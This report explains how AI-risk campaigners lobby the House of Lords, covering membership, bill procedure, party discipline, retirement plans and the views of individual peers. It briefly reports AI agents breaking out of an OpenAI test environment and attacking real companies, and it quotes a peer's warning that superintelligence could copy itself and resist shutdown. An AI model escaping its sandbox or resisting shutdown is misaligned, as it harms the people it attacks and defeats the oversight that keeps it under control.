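# Lobbying the House of Lords on AI risk

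## What the House of Lords is and what AI campaigners want from it

The House of Lords is the second chamber of the United Kingdom's Parliament. Its members, known as peers, are unelected and have no constituents. They scrutinise bills, investigate the government's work through committees, question ministers and hold debates. When they disagree with the elected House of Commons, the Commons usually prevails.

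A few campaign groups have been asking peers to help bring the most powerful AI systems under binding law. They are concerned about AI risk, the danger that advanced AI escapes human control or causes a catastrophe, including human extinction. One group, the non-profit ControlAI, has briefed British lawmakers systematically since November 2024. Two years later, the prime minister was warning about AI systems that could build themselves without human control, but his government had still not introduced an AI bill.

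### Who sits in the Lords

Most members are life peers, who keep their seats until death or retirement. The prime minister awards the political peerages, opposition parties choose their own nominees, and an appointments commission vets the names for propriety. New peers can arrive in batches. According to PoliticsHome's *Sadiq Khan To Join The House Of Lords* (2026), Keir Starmer named 26 as he left office in July 2026, including the mayor of London and a former head of the civil service.

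That former official joined the crossbenchers, the peers who belong to no party group. Many crossbenchers owe their seats to what they did outside Parliament, as UK Parliament's *Diverse experience* explains, and no party tells them how to vote. The law also reserves 26 seats for Church of England bishops, who give them up when they retire from their dioceses, at 70 at the latest, according to Church in Parliament's *Lords Spiritual*.

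Some members sat by inheritance until 29 April 2026, when an act ended the right of hereditary peers to sit. An earlier act, in 1999, had removed most of them but let up to 92 stay. The House of Lords Library counted 85 still sitting in March 2026, and 29 received life peerages that let them keep their seats. The AI campaigners lost some votes through the change. At least eight hereditary peers are named supporters of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement*. Four of them (Viscount Camrose, Viscount Colville of Culross, Earl Howe and Lord Ravensdale) received life peerages. The Library lists none for Lord Bethell, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, Lord Inglewood or Lord Strathcarron, so a count of supportive votes based on ControlAI's list needs checking against current membership.

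The latest official breakdown found for this report, UK Parliament's *Lords membership* as of 21 June 2026, covers members eligible to take part in the work of the House.

| Group | Members | Share of the House |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 246 | 32% |
| Labour (in government) | 216 | 28% |
| Crossbench | 156 | 20% |
| Liberal Democrat | 74 | 10% |
| Non-affiliated | 46 | 6% |
| Bishops | 22 | 3% |
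| Democratic Unionist Party | 6 | 1% |
| Ulster Unionist Party | 3 | under 1% |
| Green Party | 2 | under 1% |
| Plaid Cymru | 2 | under 1% |
| Conservative Independent | 1 | under 1% |
| Lord Speaker | 1 | under 1% |
| Total | 775 | |

No group was close to the 388 members needed for a majority of 775. Labour, which governs with a large majority in the Commons, was 172 short in the Lords. Crossbenchers, non-affiliated peers and bishops together numbered 224, slightly more than Labour. The July appointments have since narrowed the gap between the two big parties, but still no group is close to a majority. By late November the House had 796 members, of whom 232 were Labour and 246 Conservative.

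Ministers can and do lose votes in the Lords. Peers vote "Content" or "Not Content" in a recorded vote called a division, and when the chamber votes against the government's position, the result is called a government defeat. On 20 July 2026 the government lost by 232 to 146 on an amendment about shared ownership of homes, as UK Parliament's *Social Housing Bill [HL]* (2026) shows. Fewer than half of all peers voted. Of the 232 on the winning side, 147 were Conservatives, the main opposition party. That was one more than the entire losing side, so the amendment would have passed without a single crossbencher. Independent experts in the Lords may sometimes sway a result by argument, but this one didn't depend on them.

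### How a bill becomes law

A bill is proposed legislation, and it can start in either House. The letters "HL" after a bill's title mean it began in the Lords. First reading is a formality with no debate. At second reading members debate the principle of the bill. At committee stage they go through it clause by clause and propose amendments, and at report stage they can amend it again. Third reading is the last stage in that House, though peers can still make amendments, usually to tidy up the bill. The bill then goes through the same stages in the other House.

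If the second House changes the text, the bill goes back to the first, which can accept the changes, reject them or propose alternatives. This exchange, known as ping-pong, continues until both Houses agree on the same text. Royal assent then turns the bill into an act.

UK Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill* (2026) provides an example of ping-pong between the two Houses. On 16 April 2026 the Lords considered their own amendment 11, which ministers wanted them to drop. Lord Davies of Gower moved that the House "do insist" on it, and won by 225 to 144. Such a vote sends the question back to the Commons but doesn't settle what the law will be.

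A bill's chance of becoming law depends heavily on who introduces it. Ministers introduce government bills, which get government time and usually become law. An MP or peer who is not a minister can introduce a private member's bill, which has to pass the same stages but competes for scarce debating time and has no government majority behind it in the Commons. Few become law. A legal briefing published by Mondaq in autumn 2026 describes private members' bills as more a way to raise awareness and put pressure on ministers than a realistic path to legislation.

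Baroness Smith of Llanfaes, a Plaid Cymru peer, used one in just this way in October 2026. As reported by Llewelyn, in *Labour must honour its manifesto and replace House of Lords*, her bill would oblige the government to start consulting on a replacement for the Lords within six months of becoming law. Labour had promised such a replacement at the 2024 election, and her stated aim was to make the government "honour its own promise". (Another peer, Lord Scriven, complained that Labour had committed to consult but not to a date. The chamber that AI campaigners are courting has been awaiting abolition or reform, on and off, for a long time.)

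For campaigners, an amendment to a government bill has an advantage over a private member's bill. Ministers want the government bill to pass, so they have to deal with whatever the Lords have attached to it.

### What the campaigners ask for

ControlAI invites lawmakers to sign a short statement. It opens by citing Nobel laureates, AI scientists and the heads of leading AI companies, who have said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority". It then distinguishes specialised AI, such as systems for science and medicine, from superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human ability across all or nearly all domains. ControlAI says specialised AI brings growth and better public services, whereas superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". The statement ends by calling on the UK to secure the benefits and limit the risks by "delivering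 on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

The statement does not call for a ban, but elsewhere ControlAI calls for prohibiting the development of superintelligence and encourages the public to ask their MPs for legislation to do so. The statement's demand for binding rules is easy to confuse with a ban, but the two would produce very different laws. Binding rules would let a company keep building powerful systems if it met certain conditions, while a ban would stop it from building superintelligence whatever precautions it took. Peers who sign the statement agree that superintelligence would threaten security. That may bring them close to supporting a ban, but signing does not commit them to one.

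The fullest recent account of what binding rules might contain comes from *Guardrails for growth* (2026), published on 18 November by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs. The committee found that the UK has no legislative framework for the safety of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, tests such models but is not a regulator. It depends on companies' voluntary cooperation, which guarantees neither access to a model before release nor disclosure when something goes wrong.

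The committee counted ten gaps of this kind, including the lack of mandatory incident reporting and of any power to halt a deployment. It wants an AI Safety and Security Bill and a separate regulator to fill them. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could demand independent checks on companies' safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, and delay or prohibit deployment. These regulatory powers are strong, but a developer that satisfied the regulator could carry on.

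Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI's statement, introduced a private member's bill in the Commons to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligent AI. According to Mondaq, the bill defines such a system by whether it could cause serious damage to the security of the UK, which avoids the need to define intelligence. But a developer might find out what a system can do only after building it, which is presumably why Sobel would also let the government monitor and restrict "precursors". The bill was scheduled for second reading in the Commons on 13 November 2026, and Mondaq considered it unlikely to progress much further without government support.

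Campaigners also make smaller requests. ControlAI advised on an amendment, backed by more than ten MPs, that would let the government order UK data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. It has also drafted a complete bill, which it calls "surgical", with help from parliamentary lawyers. It has presented the bill to the prime minister's office and is looking for a parliamentarian to introduce it.

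Like ControlAI, PauseAI UK lobbies parliamentarians. It is the British branch of a volunteer movement that wants to halt the training of the most powerful AI systems. Some peers want AI bills for reasons that have little to do with fears of extinction. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, opened a short debate on 4 June 2026 on the case for a cross-sector AI regulation bill and said there was such a case, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 4th June 2026* (2026). Such a bill would cover AI across the economy, while ControlAI's statement is aimed at a few very powerful systems.

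Even the campaign's champions vary in what they want. Baroness Berger, a former Labour MP, is leading the push for ControlAI's cause in the Lords. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026), she describes success as formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails. She also wants "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI capabilities. The two aims are compatible, but an activist who hopes to slow the whole field down might dislike the second.

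### The bill that Labour promised

The "promise" in ControlAI's statement comes from Labour's 2024 general election manifesto, which pledged "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in Hansen's *Burnham, neoliberalism and AI*). ControlAI's demand follows that wording closely, which makes it easy for a Labour peer to sign because it asks the government to do what the party said it would do.

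The pledge, as quoted, concerns a handful of companies and leaves out the many businesses that merely use AI. People, including Hansen, often describe it more broadly as a pledge of comprehensive AI legislation, and peers have complained that the comprehensive law they expected from Starmer's government never came. The government has not delivered either version. Hansen, a critic of Labour's closeness to the technology industry, thinks it soon abandoned the pledge for something much weaker.

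Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in July 2026. The Financial Times, quoted in The Week's *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*, described AI as a "largely peripheral" matter for him at the time. Pressure grew over the following months. AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by operating other software) broke out of a test environment at OpenAI and attacked real companies. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for comprehensive AI legislation. The government replied on 20 November by stressing the role of existing regulators. At the end of that month, the Department for Work and Pensions suffered a cyberattack, which Burnham suspects AI tools made possible, and the AI Security Institute wrote a letter about the growing risks.

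On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, the panel of senior MPs that questions the prime minister, that humans must always retain control over AI systems. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) says he offered a Cabinet committee on AI that he would chair, and an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", to be negotiated while Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The agreement would cover human oversight, openness about risks and incidents, independent checks on developers, and keeping AI out of the hands of bad actors.

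The list did not include a domestic AI bill. When the committee asked about one, Burnham indicated that common international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). But he accepted that governments might have to start on safeguards before the G20 leaders meet in November 2027. As of 2 December 2026, there was no timetable for legislation.

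This is a real change of tone that campaigners can fairly be pleased with, but it's much less clear that it brings a law any closer. Governments normally announce their main bills in the King's Speech, which opens each session of Parliament, and the next one is not expected before late 2027, according to Mondaq's briefing. Ministers could introduce an AI bill sooner, but nothing Burnham has said suggests that they will.

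Meanwhile, the government does intend to pass a Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which toughens the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. Burnham conceded to the Liaison Committee that it does not fully address the wider problems of AI. But it is a government bill, and peers can amend it. With no AI bill to improve and a private member's bill likely to fail, what can campaigners get from a chamber that can delay and amend but rarely has the last word?

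## Why peers without constituents agree to meet campaigners

MPs have a reason to meet campaigners because the campaigners and some of the people who signed their petition may be constituents who can vote at the next election. Peers have no constituents, yet some still meet campaigners, and a number have gone on to sign ControlAI's statement. Several features of the Lords might explain this, and some of these explanations are much better supported by evidence than others.

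### No voters to please

IACL-AIDC Blog's *Accountability and the Tripartition of Houses of Parliament in the United Kingdom* points out that MPs formally answer to their constituents, but win their seats on a party's platform and largely have to conform to it if they want the party's support at the next election. A campaigner who asks an MP to go further than the party on AI is therefore asking the MP to risk their career for a few votes. A peer who did the same would keep their seat, because nobody can deselect a member of the Lords for spending a year on a subject that the party leadership finds embarrassing or dull.

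Peers don't have to worry about losing votes, so they are free to meet campaigners about superintelligence. But this doesn't explain why they would want to, since they are equally free to take up any other issue.

A better explanation is that peers have more time. MPs spend much of their week helping constituents with problems such as housing, benefits and visas, and peers have no constituents. In *The Challenge of Lords Reform* (2026), Alexander Horne, a lawyer who advised committees in both Houses, describes MPs as "over-pressed with constituency issues" and adds that peers don't have to spend time campaigning for their seats. Horne is arguing against an elected second chamber, so he has a reason to make the present one look good, but his point about constituency work hardly depends on his judgement.

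It's less clear that peers spend the spare hours on Parliament. Many have other jobs, and some rarely turn up.

### A chamber that revises bills

Peers who do attend need something to work on. Horne calls the Lords "principally a revising chamber" and reports a real appetite for technical scrutiny, with experienced members clamouring to join the select committees that run inquiries. In a lecture published by the Hansard Society, the Lord Speaker, who presides over the chamber, put its contribution to "scrutiny and revision" first among the facts about it. Both are insiders, so they are likely to describe the Lords favourably.

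The chamber's workload gives peers a reason to meet campaigners. Peers spend more than half of the House's time on bills, according to The Week's *Reforming the House of Lords*. Between November 2023 and May 2024 they considered 2,377 changes to 67 bills, about 35 per bill, and debated for more than 780 hours. Ministers propose many amendments to their own bills, but somebody has to think of the rest, draft them and explain to colleagues why the bill needs them. A campaigner who brings a workable amendment is offering the peer help with this work.

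The same peer may have less use for a general warning about AI. If this explanation is right, peers should be more receptive to campaigners when a relevant bill is going through the House than when campaigners can only talk about the danger.

Peers are also short of staff. MPs get public money to employ a small office. Most peers can claim only a flat allowance for the days they attend, and they pay for any help themselves. A peer who wants to speak on frontier AI will often do the reading alone, so two clear pages from someone who knows the subject can save an evening's work. (The campaigner does have competition. The House of Lords Library writes impartial briefings that any member can use.)

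This is probably the most convincing of the practical explanations, and also the hardest to test, because peers don't usually say who supplied the facts in their speeches. But a peer who has no help with research probably has no help with the inbox either, so the briefing may go unread.

### How closely party peers follow the whip

People often say that party discipline is weaker in the Lords than in the Commons. Each party has whips, members who pass on its voting instructions and try to enforce them, but whips in the Lords have little to threaten anyone with. They can't take away a peer's seat, and a peer of 75 who has already been a minister may not want another promotion.

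Party peers mostly vote together. On 14 December 2020, when the Conservatives were in government, all 211 government-side peers who voted in one division voted the same way, according to TheyWorkForYou's *House of Lords* (2020). In a rebellion a month earlier, 15 government-side peers voted one way and 190 the other, according to TheyWorkForYou, so about 7% broke ranks. The Conservatives were just as united in opposition on 28 January 2026, when they voted 178 to 0 in a division on a bill about schools and children's wellbeing, according to Parallel Parliament.

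Three divisions are too few to show how peers behave in general, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that party peers decide each vote for themselves. The Commons has stricter whips, yet PoliticsHome's *The Professor Will See You Now* describes MPs of all parties growing more willing to vote against their party's line, and calls backbench dissent "a fact of parliamentary life". Members of the two Houses may therefore vote in fairly similar ways, even though parties' powers to punish them differ a good deal.

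Nobody can make peers vote together, so they most likely do it because they want to. Groups tend to stick together even without rewards and punishments, and many party peers have belonged to their party for decades. The Electoral Reform Society's *Party over Principle* (2015) found that a quarter of the political appointments to the Lords between May 1997 and March 2015 went to former MPs. These people agree with their party on most things. On a bill they haven't read, they will probably trust the colleague who has.

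A party peer can take a meeting, ask a question, give a speech or sign a statement without much trouble from the whips, but will probably follow the party's instruction, if there is one, when a division comes. Persuading a backbencher therefore adds one voice in debate, while persuading the spokesperson who advises the party on the bill could bring in more than a hundred votes at once if the party is the Conservatives or Labour.

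### What crossbench independence is worth

Crossbenchers have no party whip to follow. Meg Russell and Maria Sciara's *Independent Parliamentarians En Masse* (2009) counted around 200 members without a party whip, from fields such as law, science, the civil service and the voluntary sector. It found that crossbenchers have their own group organisation and ethos. The Electoral Reform Society warned in 2015 that crossbenchers do not make the Lords non-partisan, since over 70% of members took a party whip. In June 2026 party groups still made up about 71% of the House.

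Crossbenchers vote independently. In the five divisions below, they sometimes split almost evenly and sometimes voted nearly as one. The vote counts come from Parallel Parliament's *Lord Powell of Bayswater Alert Sample* and its records for Lord Cromwell and Lord Russell of Liverpool. The last column shows the result without the crossbenchers' votes. All figures give votes for, then votes against.

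| Bill and date | Whole House | Crossbenchers | Without crossbenchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water (Special Measures) Bill, 20 November 2024 | 82–172 | 10–11 | 72–161 |
| Water (Special Measures) Bill, 20 November 2024 | 279–136 | 32–9 | 247–127 |
| Data (Use and Access) Bill, 2 June 2025 | 242–116 | 57–4 | 185–112 |
| Data (Use and Access) Bill, 4 June 2025 | 221–116 | 51–2 | 170–114 |
| Armed Forces Commissioner Bill, 11 June 2025 | 265–161 | 18–26 | 247–135 |

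The crossbenchers changed none of these results. They came closest on 4 June 2025, but the House would still have carried the motion by 172 to 165 if every crossbencher who took part had voted the other way. These five divisions were not chosen to be representative, and close votes do happen. But the pattern also held in the years after most hereditary peers left in 1999, when opposition parties usually decided divisions. They voted together, even though many of their members stayed away, and the votes of independents and party rebels seldom changed the result.

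Low turnout is part of the reason. Between 21 and 61 crossbenchers voted in each of the five divisions. The highest figure is about 39% of the 156 crossbenchers in June 2026, and the group was probably larger in 2025, before its hereditary members left. The Electoral Reform Society found that political appointees generally attended more than independents.

Crossbenchers usually don't hold the balance in votes, despite their popular image as wise independents who do, but they are still worth a campaigner's time. A crossbencher who opens a debate or proposes an amendment gives peers of every party something to support without giving a rival party the credit. A crossbencher persuaded in a meeting is also more likely than a party peer to vote accordingly, if they attend, because no whip will later tell them to vote otherwise.

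### Reasons to ignore a campaigner

Voters cannot punish peers for ignoring letters, and peers have no duty to reply to the public. This makes mass emails, the standard tool of mass campaigning, less effective. An MP who receives five hundred copies of the same email from one constituency learns that many people there might care enough to vote on the issue, while a peer learns only that a campaign group has a mailing list. With no assistant to sort the messages, the peer may also come to resent whoever organised them.

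Many peers are rarely in the House for campaigners to persuade. The present rule requires them to attend only once in each parliamentary session, which typically lasts a year or more. Bishops vote infrequently, although they have no party whip and ought to be promising on a question about the survival of humanity. In the 2021–22 session, the Bishop of Durham voted in 51 of 210 divisions, the Archbishop of Canterbury in three, and the Bishops of Coventry, Derby and Ely in none, according to UK Parliament's *Members' Voting Records*.

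A peer who stays away from Westminster may still be paying attention. In the two divisions of late 2020 described above, when peers could vote remotely because of the pandemic, 68% and 70% of all members voted. Fewer than half voted in the division on shared ownership in July 2026. Although subject and timing could explain some of that gap, it's reasonable to suspect that a fair number of peers follow the business of the House but won't travel for it. A video call might reach peers who would turn down an invitation to an event in Parliament, though it won't get them to come in and vote.

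Outside jobs and shareholdings can also pull a peer away from a campaigner's cause. Such interests raised questions about Lord Mandelson, a former Labour minister who left the House in February 2026. He held a stake in Global Counsel, a lobbying firm whose clients included Palantir, which sells data analysis and AI software. According to the BBC, as cited by Mansfield in *Plaid Cymru hits out as No 10 abandons plans to strip Mandelson*, senior civil servants discussed whether the stake could look like a conflict of interest when they were considering his appointment as ambassador to Washington. Nothing in the report suggests that the stake affected how he voted in the Lords.

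Peers have to register their interests publicly, so a campaigner can look them up before asking for a meeting. A peer with a link to an AI company may still be worth meeting. One who advises such a company, for example, may understand the subject better than most colleagues and be quite willing to talk. But the link is a reason to ask early on where they stand on binding rules, and to treat friendly interest with some caution.

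### How long a supportive peer will be there

Baroness Smith of Llanfaes, the youngest peer at 30, complains in Mortimer's *The Plaid Cymru Baroness Holding Burnham's Feet to the Fire* (2026) that membership of the Lords is "a job for life". This looks attractive to a campaign that expects to need years, because a peer might stay for decades. An MP who has learned the difference between specialised AI and superintelligence may lose the seat at the next election, and the campaigner then has to start again with the winner.

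This argument is weaker than it was a year ago, now that the *House of Lords (Hereditary Peers) Act 2026* has ended membership by inheritance. According to the House of Lords Library, 31 of the hereditary members still sitting in March were crossbenchers. Ten of them received life peerages. The Conservatives kept 15 of their 44 hereditary members.

Long service evidently did not guarantee a life peerage. Of the two ControlAI supporters already mentioned, Viscount Camrose, who had served for four years, is on the Library's list of new life peers, but Lord Fairfax of Cameron, who had served for 33 years in two spells, is not. Parties chose their own nominees, and the Conservatives had told ministers that they relied on some of their hereditary members to act as spokespeople and sit on committees.

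Camrose's new title is Lord Berry, but the House still calls him Viscount Camrose because members go by their senior title. So a campaigner can't tell from a name whether a hereditary peer has kept a seat. Those who lost their seats may still be useful contacts. In April 2026 the House considered a proposal to give them the same access to the building as retired members (Westminster Brief, *House of Lords Commission*, 2026). They can talk to old colleagues, but they can't vote or propose amendments.

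A retirement age would remove many more peers. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised that peers would leave at the end of the Parliament in which they turned 80. The House of Lords *Retirement and Participation Committee* began work on the details in December 2025 and reported on 15 July 2026. Its remit included ways to make the change without an act of Parliament. Under the plan described in Full Fact's *Is the government on course to introduce a mandatory retirement age* (2026), peers aged 85 would have to leave from 8 July 2029, and the age would then fall one year at a time until it reached 80, to avoid a "cliff edge of departures". New members would agree in writing to leave by their 80th birthday.

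UK Parliament's *Peers* (2026) calculates that a flat age limit of 80, applied on 8 July 2029, would remove 250 of the House's current members. The crossbenches would lose many of theirs. The percentages in the table are approximate because they compare the number removed from each group with that group's size in June 2026.

| Group | Members, June 2026 | Aged 80 or over by 8 July 2029 | Share of group |
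|---|---|---|---|
| Crossbench | 156 | 68 | 44% |
| Liberal Democrat | 74 | 32 | 43% |
| Labour | 216 | 72 | 33% |
| Conservative | 246 | 63 | 26% |

Under the committee's gentler timetable, 147 members would leave in the first year, 38 of them crossbenchers. By July 2034, 93 of today's crossbenchers, well over half, would have left. Prime ministers will appoint others, but campaigners will have to brief them from scratch.

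The committee also wants peers to attend at least 20% of sitting days, averaged over two sessions. Shipton, in *Welsh Lib Dem peers are facing extinction*, puts the average session at around 170 days, which makes the requirement about 34 days a session. This would cost campaigners little. It would mostly remove people who were never going to be there for a vote, and it might persuade a few others to come in more often. (A peer could meet it without ever speaking or voting.)

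Neither rule is in force. The government replied to the committee on 26 November 2026 in the Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the Retirement and Participation Committee's Report* (2026), where campaigners can check the plan's dates before relying on an older supporter beyond 2029. Burnham also wants to replace the Lords with a "senate of the regions and nations", but he has reportedly left major reform to the next term, according to Brake (2026) in *Starmer's Lords legacy is his leadership in microcosm*. Llewelyn reports that many peers in the October debate on Baroness Smith's bill supported some kind of reform but opposed scrapping the chamber. On past form, the Lords will outlast this government, but its membership will be rather different.

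Some supporters will choose to leave, as peers have been able to retire since 2014. Lord Browne of Ladyton, a former defence secretary, wrote about AI "as I retire from the House of Lords" in *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a 2026 commentary for the Royal United Services Institute, a defence think tank. He compares the danger to nuclear war and calls on Britain to ban the development of superintelligence at home, then build a coalition of states to ban it everywhere. This goes well beyond the binding rules that ControlAI's statement asks for. Browne can still make the case in public after he leaves, but another peer will have to table an amendment and vote for it.

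## Choosing which peers to approach

The House of Lords has nearly 800 members, far more than a small campaign group can brief properly. Even ControlAI, a well-organised campaign, had 93 supporters at Westminster by May 2026, about half of them peers, a year and a half after it began briefing lawmakers. A campaigner starting out would do better to pick a few dozen peers, and to choose them by which of five things each can do, since hardly anyone can do them all: explain the science with authority, table amendments, bring party colleagues along, get through to ministers, and attract the press.

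### Scientists

Lord Tarassenko, a crossbencher, probably knows as much as any peer about how AI systems work. According to the House of Lords Appointments Commission's *Two new non-party-political peers* (2024), he specialises in applying machine learning and signal processing to healthcare. He has written 320 journal papers, holds 32 patents and has founded four university companies, according to Reuben College's *Lionel Tarassenko*.

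He thinks advanced general-purpose AI carries real risks, but on 29 January 2026 he told the House that a moratorium on superintelligence would be unenforceable (Parallel Parliament, 2026). He asked ministers instead to consult on giving the AI Security Institute a basis in law and compelling companies to open their models for safety testing. These proposals are quite close to the binding rules in ControlAI's statement but fall far short of a ban.

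Lord Rees of Ludlow, another crossbencher, is an astrophysicist and a former president of the Royal Society. The Entrepreneurs Network's *Artificial Intelligence?* mentions that he also co-founded Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Despite this background, he said on 4 June 2026 that talk of human extinction "may be an exaggeration", according to Parallel Parliament. He worries less about a takeover by superintelligence than about failures or sabotage of electricity grids, satellite navigation and the internet that could spread around the world. Campaigners would do better to consult him on network security than to ask him to argue for banning superintelligence.

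### Peers who work on technology law

Some peers have spent years getting provisions on technology into bills. Lord Holmes of Richmond, a Conservative, proposed 48 amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill alone, according to Mondaq. He sits on the Lords Communications and Digital Committee and advises Endava, a software company. His case for an AI law rests on harm that is already happening, such as AI rejecting job applicants without their knowing it was used, and companies taking creative work without paying. When he opened the June debate, he did not mention extinction or superintelligence. A campaigner could usefully bring him a well-drafted clause, but should probably not open with the risk of extinction.

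Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat, holds views much closer to the campaigners'. In Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) he declares that he is a consultant on AI policy for the law firm DLA Piper, and says he has co-chaired the all-party parliamentary group on AI, an informal group of MPs and peers, for nine years. He remains optimistic about AI's potential but is "increasingly alarmed about our trajectory", because nobody has a method for controlling systems smarter than humans. He signed an international call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree it can be done safely and the public supports it. He tends to give his party's closing speech in AI debates, so he may influence how some 70 colleagues vote.

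Baroness Kidron, a crossbencher and former film director, led the Lords in their long dispute with the Commons over AI and copyright, according to the Hansard Society's *Parliament Matters Bulletin* (2025). She supports ControlAI's statement but explains the danger in her own way. In the debate of 8 January 2026 (reproduced by Parallel Parliament, 2026), she argued that AI becomes unsafe when companies develop it for profit without accountability, and when the state relies on systems it can neither inspect nor stop using. A briefing for her should therefore say who would be responsible when a system goes wrong, rather than dwell only on how clever the machines might become.

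### Former ministers

Lord Browne of Ladyton, the Labour former defence secretary, can compare AI with nuclear weapons from experience. In his RUSI article, he writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument, whereas a superintelligent system could copy itself, improve itself and resist being shut down. Few campaigners could make that comparison to a minister or a newspaper with the same authority. But he was retiring when he wrote the article, so he can now help only from outside the House.

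Viscount Camrose, a Conservative, was the minister for AI in the last government and still has a seat. In July 2023 he defended a "proportionate, outcomes-focused and adaptable" approach to regulation, according to UK Parliament's *Lords debates development of advanced artificial intelligence*. He has gone further since leaving office, and wants binding global rules with "tripwires" for very powerful models, including tests and off switches, according to City AM's *MPs push for stricter AI rules as UK lags*.

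In January 2026, apparently speaking for his party, Camrose asked for an internationally agreed definition of artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches people across most tasks) and better-coordinated global standards. He doubted that national rules alone would work, because the hardware, data and skills behind any large AI system are spread across the world. His past job also makes him a good person to ask why officials resist a bill.

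### Organisers and bishops

Persuading colleagues is a different skill from understanding AI. Baroness Berger, the former Labour MP who leads ControlAI's push in the Lords, told Ahmed that companies are racing towards superintelligence even though they admit it could threaten humanity's existence. She thinks global regulation would be difficult but "must urgently be the goal". She can presumably raise this with Labour peers and MPs she served with more easily than an outsider can.

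Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, also Labour, was an energy minister under Starmer. In January he told the House that he was "no Luddite", and called for safeguards on the development of superintelligence and an international agreement to back them. Labour colleagues can't easily dismiss this request as an attack on their party, because he was recently a minister and praises the government's other work on AI.

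Steven Croft, the Bishop of Oxford, asked ministers in May 2026, "Where are the laws binding development on superintelligent AI?", according to Church in Parliament's *King's Speech Debate* (2026). A few weeks later he said that AI brought "great jeopardy for the world" as well as benefits, according to its *Bishop of Oxford takes part in debate on role of AI in society* (2026). Much of what he said in those debates was about jobs, children and human dignity, and superintelligence was one worry among many. Bishops rarely vote, but a bishop can call AI a moral question without being suspected of a party motive.

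### Experts who disagree

Campaigners cannot choose which peers to approach by knowledge of technology alone, because well-informed peers disagree with them on different points. Some doubt that extinction is likely, some accept the danger but think a moratorium would fail, and others object mainly to a new regulator. The table sets out what six peers have said, including one with no technical background.

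| Peer | The danger | A ban or moratorium | New rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarassenko (crossbench, AI researcher) | Real risks from general-purpose AI | Unenforceable | Consult on compulsory safety testing |
| Rees (crossbench, astrophysicist) | Extinction "may be an exaggeration" | No stated view in the June debate | Needed, but hard to apply to rogue developers |
| Harding (Conservative, former telecoms chief executive) | "Very real fears" of losing control | Banning the technology is "a really bad idea" | Yes, after a commission |
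| Patel (crossbench, doctor) | Greatest once AI can improve itself | "Will not work" | Measured rules, with other countries |
| Markham (Conservative, former health minister) | Significant | Opposes a one-sided moratorium | Through existing regulators |
| Young of Acton (Conservative, journalist) | An "elite boondoggle" | No stated view in the June debate | Opposes a cross-sector AI regulator |

Lord Markham gave the fullest argument against a moratorium in the January debate. He said North Korea managed to build nuclear weapons even though that takes large plants that other countries can see. He argued that superintelligence would need fewer resources and be easier to hide, and that whoever built it first would probably win everything, so a country that stopped on its own would let someone worse win. He would rather spend heavily on checking models and developing a kill switch, then offer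 the switch to the world.

This is a good argument against Britain stopping alone, but a weaker one against the international agreement Hunt was proposing. Markham may also be wrong about how easily a developer could hide. Lord Goldsmith of Richmond Park, a Conservative who favours prohibition, had pointed out three weeks earlier that the most advanced systems need scarce chips and enormous data centres, which governments could monitor. A campaigner meeting Markham should be prepared to discuss chips.

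Baroness Harding of Winscombe, who used to run the telecoms company TalkTalk, wants the government to set up something like the Warnock committee, which considered the ethics of embryo research from 1982 to 1984. Its 14-day limit on such research has lasted 40 years. Her idea appeals to peers who disagree about a moratorium. Hunt, who wants one, praised the Warnock example, and Tarassenko, who thinks one is impossible, backed her proposal for a commission. Campaigners who think they have only a few years may find a commission frustratingly slow.

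Lord Young of Acton doubts that AI is dangerous and dislikes the idea of regulating it. He argued in June that regulation would favour large companies that can afford compliance departments, and that AI firms already have commercial reasons to be safe. A hostile column in The New World, *AI isn't a threat, says noted science expert Toby Young*, quotes him as calling alarm about AI "yet another elite boondoggle". Distrust of the industry can also lead peers to doubt the risk. Baroness Bennett of Manor Castle, a Green, sees much hype about human-level AI and suspects that language models will never reach it.

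A campaigner can leave Young until last. The others in the table are worth a meeting if the campaigner asks for something they already accept. Tarassenko might do more for compulsory testing than a committed supporter because he has told the House that a moratorium would not work.

### Using the public record

Most of the information a campaigner needs is free. Hansard, the official report of debates, shows which peers have spoken about AI and what views they expressed. UK Parliament's speakers' lists also give each peer's party and type of membership. For example, the list for the 2024 debate on Holmes's AI bill describes Lord Freyberg as an "excepted hereditary", so a campaigner would need to check whether he still has a seat.

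Committee reports help show what their members were willing to agree on. Lord Strasburger, a Liberal Democrat, cites one in Parallel Parliament's *Large Language Models and Generative AI (Communications and Digital Committee Report)*. The committee gave existential risks from AI a "non-zero likelihood", but did not expect them within three years. A campaigner meeting someone who sat on that committee can start from this finding and ask whether they still think the danger is that far off.

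The register of interests lists peers' outside jobs, shareholdings and sponsored travel. Consolidate's *Lord Ranger of Northwood*, a reformatted copy of one peer's entries, shows a communications consultancy for an IT company and a trip to Washington in March 2026 that a cryptocurrency group paid for. Such entries suggest which arguments a peer hears most often, though they don't prove that anyone has bought his opinion. (Consolidate also puts Ranger's total earnings at £0, directly above the consultancy. The zero presumably means that the site had no amount to add up.)

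Declarations elsewhere can add detail. UK Parliament's *Declaration of Interests as of 16 November 2021* (2021) shows that Lord Arbuthnot of Edrom, who was then chairing a Lords committee studying national risks, declared a role with the defence company Thales and a fee from the Swiss government for moderating a discussion on cyber security.

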